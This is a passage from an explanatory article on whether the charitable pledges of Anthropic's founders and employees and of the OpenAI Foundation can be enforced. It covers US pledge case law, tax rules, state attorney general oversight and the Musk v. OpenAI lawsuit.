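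Each employee chooses which causes to support. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

### A thousand shares by either route

Suppose an employee who joined in 2022 has pledged 1,000 vested shares that she is free to transfer. At the 23 November price, they are worth $87,640. She gives them to her donor-advised fund, and Anthropic adds 3,000 Class N shares. The account now holds 4,000 shares worth $350,560, and she cannot take any of it back. If a colleague hired in 2025 also gives 1,000 shares, his account ends up with 2,000, worth $175,280.

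The sponsor still has to sell the shares. If the price drops by a quarter first, her account falls to $262,920. She then recommends a $50,000 grant to a research group, and the sponsor pays it. The other $212,920 stays in the account until she decides what to do with it. Of the original $350,560, only the $50,000 grant has so far reached a group that can spend it.

A founder who also has 1,000 shares might promise 80% of them. The promise covers 800 shares, worth $70,112 that day, but he still owns all 1,000 and can sell them, borrow against them or withdraw the promise. No sponsor or account is involved, and no one has announced a match for him. If the price then dropped by a quarter, charity would still have received nothing and the promised shares would be worth $52,584.

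He might well give the 800 shares eventually. If he gives them through a donor-advised fund, he will only then have done what the employee did on the first day, and the wait for grants will begin. The real founders are in the same position, but with about 243 million shares each instead of 1,000. Most of those shares remain under sale restrictions for up to a year after the IPO.

It is possible to give up Anthropic shares early. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. A spokesperson told the New York Times about the transfer, according to KSL. The couple can no longer spend the money on themselves, but the nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders can't track what happens to the money.

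### What other AI founders have pledged

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024. Signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. In their pledge letter, Altman and Mulherin said they meant to support technology that helps create abundance.

Altman reportedly had no OpenAI shares to pledge. He told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he held no equity in the company, and reports at the time of the 2025 recapitalization said it gave him none. His fortune, which Forbes put at around $1 billion when he signed, came mainly from investments in other companies. He pledged more than half of his wealth, which at that valuation would be over $500 million, less than 1% of what the Anthropic founders' pledge is worth now. The pledge applies to wealth of every kind, so it would cover any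 stake OpenAI later gives him.

The Giving Pledge asks for a smaller share than the Anthropic founders promised, but it sets the signatory's death as a deadline, while the founders have set no deadline. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier AI, also signed the Giving Pledge. Fore notes that critics complain most signatories have yet to follow through.

In October 2026, Musk wrote on social media that in 2027 he would give one of his shares in SpaceX, which now owns his AI business, to "every kid in America". Reuters counted 72 million children and put the cost at $11 billion, according to IBTimes UK. The gift would take about 1% of the 6.42 billion shares Musk held in June. He has named the recipients, the number of shares and the year, all of which the Anthropic founders left open, so it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether he has done it. But the shares would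 go to children regardless of wealth, and none would go to a charity.

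## Whether a promise to give can be enforced in court

American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift. If an uncle promises his niece $10,000 and then changes his mind, she can't sue him for the money, even if he put the promise in writing and meant it. Contract law is mostly about bargains, and she gave him nothing for his promise.

Lawyers call a promise to give to charity a charitable subscription. Most courts start from the rule that such a promise generally can't be enforced, but a charity has two main ways around it.

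One ground for enforcing a promise to give is consideration, which means something given or promised in return. It can be very small, but it has to be part of an exchange. If a university agrees to name a laboratory after a donor in return for $10 million, the naming is consideration. If the university just holds a dinner to celebrate the pledge, the dinner isn't consideration, because the donor didn't promise the money to get a dinner.

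The other is reliance, which lawyers call promissory estoppel. The charity acts because of the promise, for example by signing a building contract, and would lose out if the donor withdrew. New York's courts apply ordinary contract law to this situation. Under *I. & I. Holding Corp. v. Gainsburg* (1938), a pledge is an offer, and the charity accepts it by taking on a liability in reliance on it.

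### A memorial fund and a failed college

In June 1921 Mary Yates Johnston signed a pledge of $5,000 to Allegheny College in Pennsylvania, payable thirty days after her death. In a note on the back, which she also signed, she named the gift the Mary Yates Johnston Memorial Fund and directed that it be used to educate students for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in December 1923, but the following July she told the college that she was withdrawing the promise. After she died, the college sued her executor, a bank, for the remaining $4,000.

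The college won by five votes to two. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, Cardozo (1927) reasoned that the college, by accepting the $1,000, took on a duty to publicise the fund under Johnston's name, and that this duty was what she got in return for her promise. It didn't matter how small a burden the duty placed on the college. He added that New York already treated reliance as equivalent to consideration in charity cases, but he didn't need that rule here. Judge Kellogg, dissenting, thought Johnston had offered a gift and asked for nothing, and saw no reason to strain to treat it as a trade. Kellogg probably described Johnston's intentions more accurately, but Cardozo's ruling gives every charity a reason to offer to name something after its donors.

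Iowa's supreme court decided a group of cases about pledges to Charles City College, which closed in May 1968 with many pledges unpaid. Philip Bissonnette had signed a printed form stating that he intended to subscribe $5,000, and had paid $2,000 of it. The college's receiver sued his estate for the balance and lost. In *Pappas v. Bever*, McCormick (1974) explained that an expression of intention is not a promise, and that Bissonnette's two payments did not turn it into one.

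The court did enforce a $15,000 pledge to the same college from Northwestern Bell, a telephone company. The college's pledge form would not have bound the company, but its local office manager apparently had none to hand, so he wrote a letter confirming that the company had approved the contribution and would pay it in three equal instalments. John Salsbury, who sued, had chaired the college's board and personally guaranteed its debt to a supplier. He hadn't seen the letter until the trial, so he could hardly claim to have relied on its wording. But Harris (1974), in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Company*, thought it more honest to enforce charitable promises as a matter of public policy than to invent consideration for them, provided that the promise was "unequivocal". Two judges dissented.

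### Section 90(2) and the courts that resisted it

Harris took his rule from a draft of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement has no force in a state until its courts adopt it, which they often do.

Under the general rule on reliance in section 90(1), a promise binds if the promisor should have expected somebody to act on it, somebody did act on it, and a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it. Section 90(2) relaxes this rule for charities by making a charitable subscription binding "without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance" (forbearance means deciding not to do something). The charity still has to show that injustice would follow if the court did not enforce the promise.

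On that last condition, the official comments list reliance among the things a court may weigh when it looks for injustice, although they add that a probability of reliance is enough for a charity. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) argues that the comments bring back much of what the text removed, and that this may be one reason so few courts have adopted the rule. Only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have done so without qualification.

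Maryland's highest court considered the draft and refused to follow it. In autumn 1974 Milton Polinger pledged $200,000 to the United Jewish Appeal at a meeting in a Jerusalem hotel. The organisers had chosen him beforehand as a pacesetter, to encourage the thirty or so men in the room to give more. He signed a card promising to pay, and $133,500 was still unpaid when he died two years later.

Orth (1979), in *Maryland National Bank v. United Jewish Appeal Federation of Greater Washington, Inc*, held that Polinger's estate did not have to pay the rest of his pledge. The charity had not borrowed money or signed any contract because of the pledge. It normally collected about 95% of what people promised and budgeted for the shortfall, so it had paid out everything it planned to without Polinger's balance. Its fundraisers had used his name to persuade others, but nobody could identify a donor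 who gave more because of him, and Orth called the use of his name a fundraising technique. The result is a little perverse, because a charity that budgets sensibly for unpaid pledges makes them harder to enforce.

Ten years later Massachusetts avoided the question. A dying man had told his rabbi, on four or five visits and in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000. The synagogue included the money in its budget and planned to turn a storage room into a library named after him. He died without putting the promise in writing. Liacos (1989), in *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo*, ruled for the estate. The budget entry only recorded the synagogue's hope of receiving the money. The planned library didn't make the promise enforceable either, because there was no evidence that the man had made his promise in order to get it. Even assuming that section 90 applied,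 Liacos saw no injustice in leaving an oral promise unpaid.

Other states apply different tests. According to The Florida Bar, Florida's supreme court requires the donor to have named a specific purpose and the charity to prove actual, substantial reliance. Pennsylvania enforces pledges more readily. *Matter of Wirth*, a dispute over a $150,000 pledge to Drexel University, describes consideration under Pennsylvania law as including a promise's effect on other donors, which is close to the argument that failed for Polinger's pledge.

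The cases that charities lost don't give donors much assurance that they can break a pledge. Drennan thinks the law is wrong, but concedes in *Charitable Pledges* that courts almost always enforce charitable pledges, often when there is very little consideration or reliance.

### California and Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a court would probably apply Delaware or California law. Neither is one of the two states on Abely's list.

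California's courts decide case by case whether a pledge is enforceable, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). A 1906 decision supports enforcing an unconditional promise to pay for a building or scholarship fund that will carry the donor's name. A 1929 decision, in a suit by the University of Southern California over a pledge, concerns reliance, where the donor knew or should have known that the charity would take on significant costs.

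California also has an older, more unusual route to enforcement. In *Christian College v. Hendley* (1874), which concerned a promise to help set up a college, the court treated the subscribers' promises as consideration for one another. This theory applies only if the subscribers share an aim that they can't achieve unless all of them pay. Abely notes that critics call the theory circular. Courts in some states, including Delaware, have rejected it.

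Under *Danby v. Osteopathic Hospital Association* (1954), Delaware's leading case, a donor can revoke a bare promise to a charity until the charity has relied on it and put itself in a legal position that it can't leave without substantial injury. A hospital that has signed a contract with a builder is in such a position.

### Testing the pledges

The cases suggest asking five questions about any pledge: who made a promise rather than stating a plan, which charity they promised to pay, how much, by when, and what the charity gave or did because of the promise. A missing date is the easiest gap to fill, since a court can infer a reasonable deadline. If the pledge names no recipient, the problem is much worse, because no charity can show that it is owed anything.

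| | The Foundation's $25 billion | The Anthropic founders' 80% | A signed grant agreement | A completed share transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promisor | The Foundation | Each founder separately | The funder | None needed |
| Named recipient | None | None | The grantee | The new owner of the shares |
| Definite amount | Yes | A percentage of "wealth" or of equity | Yes | The shares transferred |
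| Date | None | None | Usually a payment schedule | Already done |
| Consideration or reliance | None apparent | None apparent | Usually one or both | None needed |
| Who could sue | No charity | No charity | The grantee | The new owner, if the donor tried to take the shares back |

The case for enforcing the Foundation's $25 billion commitment is stronger than the case for enforcing the founders' pledge, but still not strong enough. The word "commitment" is closer to the telephone company's letter than to Bissonnette's form, and the amount is clear. But no hospital or laboratory could reasonably have hired anyone because of a statement that didn't mention that hospital or laboratory. The Foundation only "expects" to invest the $1 billion in one year, which McCormick would probably have called an intention. The grants the Foundation has already paid don't make either sum enforceable, just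 as the $2,000 Bissonnette paid didn't make the rest of that pledge enforceable.

Arguably, the public gave permission for the recapitalization in exchange for the $25 billion. If so, the bargain was with state attorneys general, and they would have to enforce it, using powers over charities that don't depend on contract law. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't help a would-be grantee either, because it concerned what he was told as a donor years earlier.

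The founders' 80% pledge would be unenforceable even in Iowa. Harris did not require consideration or reliance, but he did require an unequivocal promise, and Anthropic's registration statement describes this pledge as voluntary and revocable. A Californian lawyer might use the 1874 theory to argue that each of the seven founders pledged in reliance on the others' promises. But they have no shared project that needs all seven to pay, and each can fund malaria nets or a laboratory without the others.

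A founder could still bind herself by accident. Suppose she emails a research group that she will give it $10 million next year, and the group signs a five-year lease because of it. The promise has a named promisor, an amount and a date, and the lease is the kind of legal commitment that mattered in *Danby*. The group might well win in court, even though the public pledge behind the email binds nobody. Such an email therefore matters far more to a charity in talks with a founder than the 80% pledge does.

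The 163 nonprofits that the Foundation chose for community grants in October 2026 have a stronger claim than anyone waiting for the $25 billion, because each can point to an award meant for it. A typical grant agreement also obliges the grantee to spend the money on stated work and report back, which resembles the duty that Cardozo found in the Allegheny College case. A grantee that had hired staff could also argue that it relied on the award. That argument would be weaker for one that had only put the award in next year's budget, at least in Massachusetts. The terms of the agreement may matter more, because funders often reserve the right to stop paying.

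Once a donor has transferred shares to a charity, there is no promise left to enforce. The charity owns the shares and can defend them like any other property. With a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor is the charity that owns the shares, so a food bank that an employee has in mind for her next grant has no claim on the account.

Anthropic's match for employee donations doesn't fit any of these columns, and it may be the most enforceable promise either company has made about future giving. The company used the match to attract recruits, who took jobs and in some cases permanently donated shares. A court could easily find consideration, reliance or both. An employee who had donated 1,000 shares and received no match would have a plausible claim, and the sponsor holding her account might have one too. The main obstacle would be any clause that lets Anthropic change or cancel the plan. Employees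 who have only pledged shares would have a weaker claim.

### How a binding pledge can cause a tax problem

Rich donors have one legitimate reason for keeping their pledges unenforceable. Many give through a private foundation, a charity usually funded, and often controlled, by one person or family. Federal tax law forbids self-dealing, which covers most transactions that let a foundation's insiders benefit from its assets. If an insider's pledge is legally binding, it is a debt, and it would be self-dealing for the foundation to pay it.

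Suppose a founder signs an enforceable promise to give a university $100 million, and his private foundation then pays it. The foundation could properly have made the same grant on its own account, but here the payment also cancels the founder's personal debt. He would face an initial tax of 10% of the amount, or $10 million, for each year until he corrected the transaction, and a further tax of 200% if he never did. If the pledge had been unenforceable, he would have had no debt to cancel and would owe no tax.

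So the tax result depends on state contract law. The same signed pledge card might create a debt in Iowa but not in Maryland.

The Treasury has taken a softer line on donor-advised funds. Sponsors used to worry that they would be giving a donor an improper benefit if they paid a charity to which the donor had made a binding pledge. In Notice 2017-73, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service accepted that sponsors can't easily tell a binding pledge from an expression of intent. They proposed to allow such payments on three conditions:

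- The sponsor does not mention the pledge when it makes the grant.
- The donor gets no other benefit of any significance.
- The donor does not claim a second tax deduction for the grant.

The notice allowed donors to rely on this approach until the government issued further guidance.

This may partly explain the word "revocable" in Anthropic's filing, since private foundations are among the routes the founders might use. But a founder could bind himself and then pay with shares he holds personally or through a donor-advised fund. He could also have his foundation make the promise in its own name, so that it would be paying its own debt. The OpenAI Foundation itself made the $25 billion promise, so this concern doesn't justify leaving the commitment vague.

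### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic described its founders' pledges in a document on which investors can sue. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can claim damages if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or was misleading because it left a fact out. This does not by itself require the founders to keep their pledges.

The filing only states what the founders had pledged when Anthropic filed it, so it doesn't oblige them to give. Even if a founder gives nothing for twenty years, it will still be true that by 2026 he had made a voluntary and revocable pledge. An investor would have to show that the statement was false at the time, for instance because a founder had never made the pledge or had already decided to abandon it. She would also have to convince a court that the pledge mattered to investors.

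Investors also do not obviously lose money when a founder keeps his shares. They might even gain, since charities tend to sell donated stock and heavy selling can push the price down. The employee match dilutes investors' holdings, so too much giving would hurt them more than too little. Any damages would go to the investors rather than to charities.

The filing is still useful evidence of what the founders promised. It is a better record than Amodei's essay because company lawyers check a registration statement line by line to avoid expensive errors.

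### Whether such promises should bind

Drennan objects to enforcement mainly because donors seldom agree to it. He found that about 95% of charities do not say on their pledge forms that the donor will be legally bound to pay. A donor may think she is announcing a plan, and she or her children may later discover that she has taken on a debt. In a 1943 passage that Abely quotes, a Kentucky court raised a similar concern, asking whether society really benefits when a charity that has lost nothing gets a creditor's rights over a shrunken or insolvent estate.

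A further argument against enforcing pledges of AI fortunes is that nobody knows in 2026 what the best use of $100 billion will be in 2040, so a founder bound to today's favourite causes might do less good with the money. If every public pledge were legally binding, cautious donors would also promise less, or wait, and their colleagues would have no example to follow.

Harris answered that charitable promises make possible projects that would otherwise never happen, so people who make clear promises should keep them. The legal scholar Charles Knapp, whom Abely also quotes, pointed out that charities plan each year around the total promised to them, even when none can prove it relied on a particular promise. Drennan's worry about surprised donors is reasonable for someone filling in a pledge card at a church dinner, but it hardly applies to billionaires whose lawyers carefully word their pledges.

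Uncertainty is a good reason for donors to leave the choice of causes open, but they can do that and still give up the money, as Anthropic's employees did when they put shares into donor-advised funds. A volatile share price is also a weak excuse for not giving up the money, because the amount promised in a pledge of 80% falls with the donor's fortune.

Even a legally binding promise may go unpaid if the charity is unwilling to sue. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge, but dropped the claim within days. A university that depends on donations has good reason to avoid suing a donor's family, and a research group hoping for a second grant from an Anthropic founder would be at least as reluctant to sue.

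## What attorneys general can require of a nonprofit that controls an AI company

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, is better placed to challenge the OpenAI Foundation than a hospital or laboratory that hopes for a grant. An attorney general has no grant to lose and doesn't have to prove that the Foundation made anyone a binding promise. Because attorneys general supervise charities, their powers cover everything the Foundation owns and don't depend on its announced $25 billion commitment.

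### What the law asks of the Foundation's directors

The directors of an American charity owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deciding sensibly, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the charity's purpose rather than for their own or someone else's benefit. Suppose the Foundation's directors take advice on OpenAI's share price and delay $5 billion of grants for three years because they expect the shares to double. A court would very likely leave that decision alone, even if the shares then halved, because judges are reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions. If the directors delayed the grants to protect the price of their own shares, they would breach the duty of loyalty, and a court could step in.

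A charity must also use its assets for its charitable purpose, so the Foundation's board can't pay itself a dividend or sell OpenAI shares cheaply to a friend. But it may hold investments, and neither duty sets an amount to spend each year (federal tax law has separate rules on that). The Foundation's mission to ensure that AI benefits humanity doesn't obviously require it to give away any money. Its directors can argue that controlling a careful AI company serves this mission better than grants would.

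California's attorney general gets his main powers from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. It makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California, such as the Foundation. He can investigate a charity and take it to court. Under section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code, he can sue to stop or correct a breach of a charitable trust, which here means property held for a charitable purpose, or to recover damages.

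Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general would normally sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. Under section 284 of the state's corporation law, that court can revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers or not using them, though this would be an extreme response to slow grantmaking.

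None of this reaches the Anthropic founders' 80%. Their shares are private property until they give them to a charity.

### Why hardly anyone else can sue

The Foundation is meant to benefit about eight billion people, but under the rule of standing, only those with a sufficient interest in a dispute may sue over it. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then decided in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that a charity's trustees could sue too. The court wanted to add to the attorney general's power without exposing charities to harassing lawsuits from the public.

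In January 2026, in Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust can also enforce it (FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on the condition that the money would move to another medical school if UCLA broke the gift's terms. When UCLA didn't appoint a qualified person, the court allowed the donor to sue.

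Most donors are in a weaker position because a gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't create a trust. Someone who gives $50 through a charity's website usually attaches no terms a court could enforce. A research group that the Foundation turns down for a grant has an even weaker claim, since it has given nothing and has no more right to the money than any other applicant. It can complain to the attorney general or ask for relator status, which is permission to bring the case in the attorney general's place. Otherwise it would need a Foundation director willing to sue the rest of the board.

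### What California and Delaware obtained in October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, each set terms for OpenAI's recapitalization. Bonta's office signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" and listed eight commitments she had required in return.

| Subject | California | Delaware |
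|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds the company's Class N shares | The Foundation keeps control, including the sole power to appoint directors |
| Safety | On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and a Foundation committee can halt a release | The same |
| Notice | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its Class N shares or a move out of California | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |
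| Monitoring | Foundation directors available to meet twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, plus a yearly public report by the company | None listed |
| Support for the Foundation | Reasonable staff time, research and technology from OpenAI Group, free of charge | Access to the company's research, products and employees |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | None listed |
| The $25 billion, or any sum to spend | None | None |

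(OpenAI's Class N shares have nothing to do with Anthropic's shares of the same name.)

The notice term gives Bonta advance warning, but the memorandum doesn't give him an express veto. If the Foundation wanted to let another company take over OpenAI Group, it would have to tell him three weeks in advance and give him all the important facts. He could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If he objected and the Foundation went ahead, he would have to ask a court to stop it.

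The required yearly report covers OpenAI Group's progress towards its mission, but the Foundation doesn't have to publish its progress towards its $25 billion pledge. Bonta can ask about grants when he meets the Foundation's directors, since OpenAI agreed to give him timely information about its operations, but the public may not learn the answers.

California's memorandum does not record any deal in which OpenAI offered the $25 billion in exchange for the attorneys general's approval, though it would be reasonable to suppose there was one. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) mentioned the pledge and the approval together in its summary of the day's news. The memorandum also states that it contains all the agreed terms and that no other understanding on the subject binds either side, which makes a separate unwritten promise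 very hard to enforce. The Delaware evidence is a little weaker, because Jennings's list comes from a press announcement and not from the statement she issued.

Bonta has one possible way around the California clause, because he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information. If OpenAI's documents had described a firm plan to spend $25 billion and the Foundation had never intended to carry it out, he could argue that OpenAI had misled him. He would need those documents and good evidence of what the directors intended at the time. A plan that the directors made honestly and later dropped would not be enough.

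Both attorneys general looked closely at what the nonprofit would receive. Jennings hired Moelis, an investment bank, to analyse the deal, and Bonta relied on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But they let the board decide how much of that wealth to spend. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), Bonta's office said that OpenAI had agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose. The closest term in the memorandum requires the Foundation's board to ensure that the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose, but sets no amount or date for spending.

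The monitoring terms could be more useful after a safety failure. If OpenAI released a model that turned out to be dangerous, Bonta could call in senior managers without waiting for the next quarterly meeting and ask whether the Foundation's safety committee had reviewed the release. He could check their answers against the contract that gives the committee its approval rights, since OpenAI must send him a copy. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report such incidents to him, and it gives him no power to order a model withdrawn. He would have to go to court or persuade the committee to act.

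### What the critics wanted

On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI replied on 15 May, after it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Its lawyers' *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petitioners had serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus.

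The petitioners can claim some credit for the change, though it's impossible to say how much. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, who had been reviewing the plan for months. The nonprofit kept control of the company and got written safety terms and free support. Those who wanted OpenAI to guarantee ongoing funding for other charities got no enforceable commitment.

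Some critics thought even the nonprofit's control was worth little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it illusory because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreements don't really address his objection, because a board can comply with every term without ever using its right to overrule the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates still had concerns, and according to its headline, critics found the deal "full of holes".

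Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, criticized the attorneys general for a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That criticism is unfair to Jennings, who started her review in October 2024. It is more justified for the last stage in California, where OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025 and Bonta's office signed about two weeks later.

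### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. His other claims included fraud and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be returned. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its duties.

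Musk's best evidence came from 2017. In September he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its leaders committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman gave similar assurances. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI could point out that Musk himself had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as a source of cash.

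In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion before trial because it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She also strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop the plan if there was a trust (Fortune, 2025).

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order let Musk's main claims against OpenAI go to trial. Musk had made many of his gifts through donor-advised funds, and OpenAI argued that he couldn't sue because he had given up ownership of the money to the funds' sponsors. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because Musk had advised the sponsors to give to OpenAI and they had done so. On that reasoning, an Anthropic employee who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund specifically for alignment research might be able to sue a recipient that spends it on something else. The employee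 would have to show that she had attached that purpose to the gift, and she could still lose, because other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge's ruling.

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*), which began on 27 April 2026. That left two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the court eventually ruled on both (Fortune, 2026).

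After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, 18 May (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The claim against Microsoft depended on the breach-of-trust claim and failed with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions if the claims were late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

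The cut-off was August 2021 for one claim and August 2022 for another, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he hadn't discovered the full extent of the change until 2023. Some evidence supported him, because OpenAI had described its 2019 for-profit subsidiary as having capped returns but apparently hadn't told him that investors could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share. But Altman had sent him the new company's terms in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The jurors gave no reasons, but this evidence makes their answer unsurprising.

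Musk promised to appeal. Other parts of the lawsuit, including competition claims, are unfinished, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal straight away. By 10 August she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal article. She had also appointed a mediator to help settle the whole case. The appeal by Musk's company xAI against OpenAI is a different case, about trade secrets. An appeal over the charity claims would be difficult, as the judge suggested after the verdict, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when somebody learned something.

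Musk lost his suit against OpenAI because he waited too long to file, but his delay doesn't stop an attorney general from suing on behalf of the public. Even if Musk had won, a hospital would have gained no claim to the pledged $25 billion, because his suit was about gifts he had already made.

### If the Foundation spent very little for ten years

Suppose that by October 2035 the Foundation has paid out $2 billion, still holds shares worth $300 billion and has no plan to pay out faster. California's attorney general would probably start by asking its directors why at one of their regular meetings. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the attorney general could open an investigation and demand records.

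To win in court, the attorney general would have to show that the directors had broken a duty. Missing the $25 billion pledge wouldn't be enough, since it never had a deadline and isn't in the memorandum. She could argue that the directors agreed to carry out the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and that a charity can't do so by merely holding $300 billion. The directors would reply that they had been carrying it out all along by controlling OpenAI Group. That reply would be fairly convincing if they had delayed or changed several risky products over the company's objections, but would sound like an excuse if they had approved everything.

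Under the memorandum, control depends on the Class N shares and not on the size of the Foundation's stake. The Foundation could sell any other shares it owns and still appoint the company's board, so the directors would be making a poor argument if they also argued that they had to keep those shares to keep control.

An email showing that directors had held back grants to support the share price before OpenAI raised money could prove a breach of loyalty. Without such evidence, a court would probably accept that the directors had made a cautious but honest decision.

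Even if the attorney general won, a judge probably would not choose which hospitals got money. The judge might order the board to adopt a spending plan with dates, or remove directors who had acted disloyally, but would have little reason to award damages for money the Foundation still had. California generally gives the attorney general ten years to bring this kind of claim, longer than Musk had, so she could still challenge decisions from 2026 in 2035.

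An attorney general might also have political reasons not to sue. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. Suing such an employer could hurt an elected official politically, even though she has no grant at stake.

An attorney general is more likely to negotiate a minimum for annual charitable spending than to win one in court. The best chance would come when OpenAI next wanted to do something that requires notice to the state, such as selling control of the company. The attorney general could then offer not to object if OpenAI committed a fixed sum to charity each year. Bonta and Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, had similar leverage in October 2025 and used it mainly to secure commitments on nonprofit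 control and safety.

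## When the money must be spent

Neither attorney general set a minimum for the OpenAI Foundation's yearly spending. Federal tax law sets one for private foundations but not for public charities, which typically raise money from many donors. The Foundation files its taxes as a public charity, although it looks like a private foundation because nearly all its wealth comes from one company.

### The payout rule and the limit on business holdings

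Section 4942 of the US Internal Revenue Code requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, excluding buildings and other property it uses directly for charity. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend that amount on grants, its own charitable projects or the reasonable costs of running them. A foundation that held $1 billion of investments throughout 2025 would have to spend about $50 million by the end of 2026.

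A foundation that had to distribute $50 million but spent only $40 million would owe a tax of 30% of the $10 million shortfall, and the same again for each further year of delay. If it still hadn't distributed the money after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) intervened, it would owe a second tax of 100% of the shortfall. But the rule sets no date by which a foundation must spend all its money, so one that earns 7% a year and pays out 5% can keep growing indefinitely.

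Section 4943 generally limits a private foundation and its insiders, such as its directors and largest donors, to a combined 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it doesn't get rid of the excess. Congress enacted both rules in 1969, partly because some rich families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little to charity.

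Both rules would apply to an Anthropic founder who gave through a private foundation. Eighty percent of an average founder's shares was worth about $17.0 billion on 23 November 2026, so her foundation would have to distribute roughly $850 million a year at that price. The limit on business holdings probably wouldn't affect it, because the law exempts a foundation that owns no more than 2% of a company, and these shares are a little over 1% of Anthropic. If she gave through a donor-advised fund instead, the yearly minimum wouldn't apply.

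### Why the OpenAI Foundation falls outside both rules

OpenAI filed its nonprofit's 2024 return on Form 990, which private foundations can't use, and answered "Yes" when the form asked whether it was a charity "other than a private foundation". To support that answer, it filled in the schedule for charities that get much of their money from government or the general public. (Charities that benefit state universities and community trusts use the same schedule, but OpenAI's nonprofit is plainly neither.)

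These charities must pass a public support test, which requires at least a third of their support over five years to come from the public. Support means gifts plus investment income such as interest and dividends. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full as public support, but gifts from any other donor count only up to 2% of total support, so one billionaire's large gift can't make a charity "public".

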